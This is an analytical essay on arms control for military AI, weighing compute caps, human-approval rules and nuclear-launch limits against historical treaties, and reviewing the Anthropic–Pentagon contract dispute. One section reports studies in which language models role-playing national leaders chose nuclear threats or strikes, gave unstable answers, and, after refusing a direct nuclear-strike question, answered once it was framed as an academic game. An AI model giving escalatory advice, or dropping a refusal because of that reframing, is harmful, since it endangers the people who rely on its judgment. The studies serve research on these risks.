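**A cap on training compute** would limit how much computation a developer may use to train one model. The closest historical parallel is the naval treaty system. Training a large model takes a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Scharre and Lamberth note that in 2020 the United States was able to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan because the factories there used American equipment.

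A foreign government could find a large data centre about as easily as it could have found a shipyard in 1930. It would be harder to tell whether the chips inside were training one enormous model or answering millions of customers' questions. British intelligence had a similar problem with the *Bismarck*, because it knew the ship existed but not how much it weighed.

Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed cap on training compute. If the computing needed to train a model of a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years a developer could obey the cap and still train a model that would have needed 27 times the permitted computing when the cap was set. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each revision would give an unhappy member a chance to leave.

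A cap would also not cover models that already exist. Unlike a battleship, a trained model is a set of files that can be copied quickly, so a country that stole one would get its benefits without a training run that others could detect.

The Washington ratios of 1922 preserved the American and British lead over Japan, but an equal cap on every training run would shrink the leader's advantage. The reluctant party would therefore probably be the country with the most chips. The naval precedent for limits lasting through a war is also poor, since Britain dropped its remaining limits in 1939.

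**A ban on autonomous attack without human approval** has more in common with the submarine rules, which submarines could obey only by surfacing and giving up their protection. A drone that must wait for a person's approval needs a working radio link, which the enemy can jam, so the rule would be the greatest handicap in the battles where the drone was most needed.

Commanders would also ask for exceptions to it, one for when the link fails, another for incoming missiles, which leave no time for approval, and another for targets in areas without civilians. Germany's navy obtained its exceptions in much the same way in the autumn of 1939.

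The soldiers under attack could seldom tell whether anyone had approved it. The repeated game gives an idea of how much that matters. Suppose a side breaks the rule in secret every month, and the enemy has a chance d of finding out each month and then stops complying for good. With the earlier scores (5 for breaking the rule alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual violation) and a chance p that the war continues, restraint pays when

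d ≥ (1 − p) ÷ p

A detection chance of 11% a month is enough if p is 0.9, but 43% is needed if p is 0.7. If autonomous attack were worth 9 instead of 5, the required chance at p = 0.9 would rise from 11% to 33%.

An 11% chance of detection is harder to reach than it sounds, because the evidence would be ambiguous and a side that acted on weak evidence would also punish violations that never happened. Armies that rely on drones would have many ambiguous incidents every day.

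Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting something visible instead. If the worry is swarms of small drones that hunt people, states could ban all armed small drones, whether or not a person steers them. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, not just the nuclear-armed ones. This would solve the visibility problem, but states would have to give up a very valuable weapon, and it is hard to imagine Ukraine or Russia accepting that.

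**A rule keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions** already exists as a set of national statements. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. Israel and North Korea have not. Outsiders cannot check the statements, because states closely guard the details of their command systems.

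The rule that humans decide on nuclear use may last anyway, because a government that hands the decision to a machine endangers itself first. In Morrow's terms, neither side gains much by breaking the rule, so it hardly needs a treaty. The exception is a state that fears a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. Such a state might also think an automatic reply would deter better. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave people less control.

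The rule's limits are less clear than its main requirement. An officer can obey it fully and still rely on AI to judge whether missiles are coming and to draft the list of responses. Jensen and colleagues expect language models to have influence here.

### Objections to the comparison

AI is a general-purpose technology, and Scharre and Lamberth accept that "no AI" could never be as clear a rule as "no gas". They compare a ban on AI to a promise in the late nineteenth century to fight without industry. But states did limit particular uses of industrial chemistry and engines, and the limits that failed did not fail because weapons such as the submarine were hard to define. An agreement on AI would likewise have to name particular uses.

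Fujimoto and Benz, at a US government laboratory, describe further differences between AI and nuclear weapons in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), drawn from an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. AI is digital, while nuclear weapons need large physical plants. AI may also change faster than diplomats can negotiate, while nuclear weapons changed over decades.

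The point about private companies is the weakest. I.G. Farben was a private company, and so were many of the shipyards that built the interwar fleets. Private ownership matters less than whether a government can make its companies obey, and the American government has shown this year that it can put heavy pressure on one.

The speed of technical change is a more serious problem. The delegates of 1899 banned gas projectiles, but Germany later released gas from cylinders instead. Scharre and Lamberth propose writing rules about purpose rather than technical detail, as states did when they banned lasers intended to blind people permanently. Such rules stay useful longer as technology changes, but they are harder to verify because purpose is harder to inspect than calibre or tonnage.

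Software causes the most trouble for inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked alike, only one of which was banned, by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers are studying what the internal parts of a model do, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

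Even a perfect inspection would go out of date quickly, since a state could change the software when the inspectors left. The warning that inspections give is roughly

time needed to break the rule − time until the next inspection

Annual inspections give the other side at least two years' warning of a battleship that takes three years to build, but monthly inspections usually give no warning of a software update that takes an afternoon. Scharre and Lamberth thought in 2022 that continuous monitoring, or controls built into the chips, might one day close this gap. They also hoped for ways to confirm how a program behaves without revealing its secrets. Until then, they considered software inspections a weak solution.

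Proposals since then have partly avoided the problem. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a situation in which a state that tries to dominate AI alone can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. It relies on spying and sabotage and needs no inspectors or signed agreement. But intelligence can be wrong. Ambros told Hitler that the Allies probably had tabun, a mistake that favoured restraint. A mistake in the other direction about a data centre could set off an attack on a country that had made no such attempt. False alarms would be more dangerous under such a regime than under any limit on compute.

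Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits and prefer to begin with confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information about military AI research. These measures would reduce noise before formal limits exist, but they would not restrain anyone who already wanted to break such limits.

### Language models as national leaders

Several research groups have put language models in the role of a national leader during a crisis. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, published the newest and largest of these studies in August 2026. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each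 prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Each model chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of its answers, and nearly all of those were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and the Claude model never chose it.

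The answers were unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Advice for North Korea included a nuclear option 31% of the time, and advice for the United States 10%. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, but the study could not measure this. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and suggesting a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear advice for three models, by 8 percentage points at most.

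The 25 scenarios on arms control bear more directly on restraint agreements. The least cooperative models, GLM and Gemini, declined to cooperate about 70% of the time. But when the team repeated a few of these questions with the option "none of the above", the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating under certain conditions. Many of the refusals may therefore come from the format, which offered only yes or no. Britain and France also attached conditions when they accepted the Geneva Protocol.

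Payne, at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. Each announced an intended action and then chose one, which could be different, from a list running from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more violent one by accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced was told.

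| Model | Games with nuclear signalling | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 14% |

Each model played 13 games, including one against a copy of itself that counts twice, so the percentages are out of 14 and 7% is a single case. GPT-5.2's two all-out attacks happened when simulated accidents turned choices that were already extreme into the most extreme one available. Gemini chose its one all-out attack deliberately. No model ever chose any of the eight available actions that were concessions or forms of surrender.

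GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Repeated-game theory predicts this when players know which round is the last. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The two studies seem to disagree about how readily models use nuclear weapons, partly because one counts use per turn and the other per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so a model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon in each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of games. The actual figures are two to three times as high. The rest of the difference probably comes from the setting of Payne's games, in which each model faces an opponent that also escalates, the game has a winner, and limited nuclear strikes are an option.

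Small changes in a prompt can greatly affect how a model handles a nuclear decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues put nine models into a contest between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons, and varied only the language of the prompt. Some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several of the nine had refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, but all of them played once the researchers presented it as a move in an academic game.

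None of these games shows what a government would do. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so nobody knows whether officers would choose nuclear threats more or less often. No officer in these studies had to decide whether to follow a model's advice. The companies have since replaced most of the models with newer ones, which may behave differently.

The games give a reason to keep AI well away from launch decisions, since an adviser that answers identical questions differently is a poor guide in a crisis. If both sides in a war used such advisers, each could mistake the other's accidents for policy, and the models in Payne's games were slow to back down.

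### Company limits and the Pentagon

The clearest early test of a limit on military AI concerned a contract. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on a court opinion, gives the sequence:

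- In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he gave the company until the 27th to accept such a term. It refused on the 26th.
- On 3 March he formally designated its products a supply-chain risk.
- On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered them removed within 180 days.

Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon argued defence software has to be available for all lawful purposes. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates basic rights.

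By September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models, according to its technology chief, Emil Michael. He said that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that soldiers preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT.

The courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but not to punish the company in its other business (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down during important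 operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought the law was meant for saboteurs and hostile states, not for a contractor that openly enforces its own terms (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

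Whatever the courts decide, the company kept its limit and the military escaped it. A limit that one supplier sets works only if the others set it too. If there are n capable suppliers and each would refuse with probability q, independently of the rest, the chance that all refuse is

qⁿ

If five suppliers decide independently and each is 80% likely to refuse, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Punishing the first to refuse makes the others less likely to do so. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and its competitors will have noticed.

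The Pentagon's refusal is what the older cases would lead us to expect. A company's terms of use bind its customer but not the customer's enemy, so the Pentagon would have given up an option without getting a promise in return. Ukraine was in the same position with landmines. Still, the dispute shows only that the Pentagon refused the restriction. Published accounts do not show that it has since used AI to attack without human approval.

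Trump then removed another means of restraint. On 5 June he signed a national security memorandum that speeds up military use of AI and revokes some of the previous government's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Companies may no longer disable or change a model that soldiers depend on without the government's approval. The memorandum also orders an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons (Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). A government can easily adopt or rewrite a national rule like this directive because no other state has a say in it.

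The White House accord that AI companies signed with Trump in September 2026 is voluntary. It is also between a government and companies, so it does not limit what possible enemies may do to each other. In Europe, a company that refused a military use could rely only on its contract, because the European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Talks between governments

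Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, within the treaty framework that produced the ban on blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so a single military power can block a text. In December 2024 the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia among the three against. The large majority shows that the worry is widespread, but by Scharre and Lamberth's criteria the votes that matter are those of the countries that build the weapons.

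The ban on blinding lasers suggests what limits on AI might be possible. It was narrow, it came before armies depended on the weapon, and it still allowed them to dazzle an enemy temporarily. Autonomous attack no longer fits these conditions well, because drones are already central to the fighting in Ukraine and autonomy makes them more useful.

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither was known to want AI to make that decision, which probably made it easy to agree. The understanding has no inspections, and neither government can see inside the other's command centres, so it depends on each government's own wish to keep humans in control.
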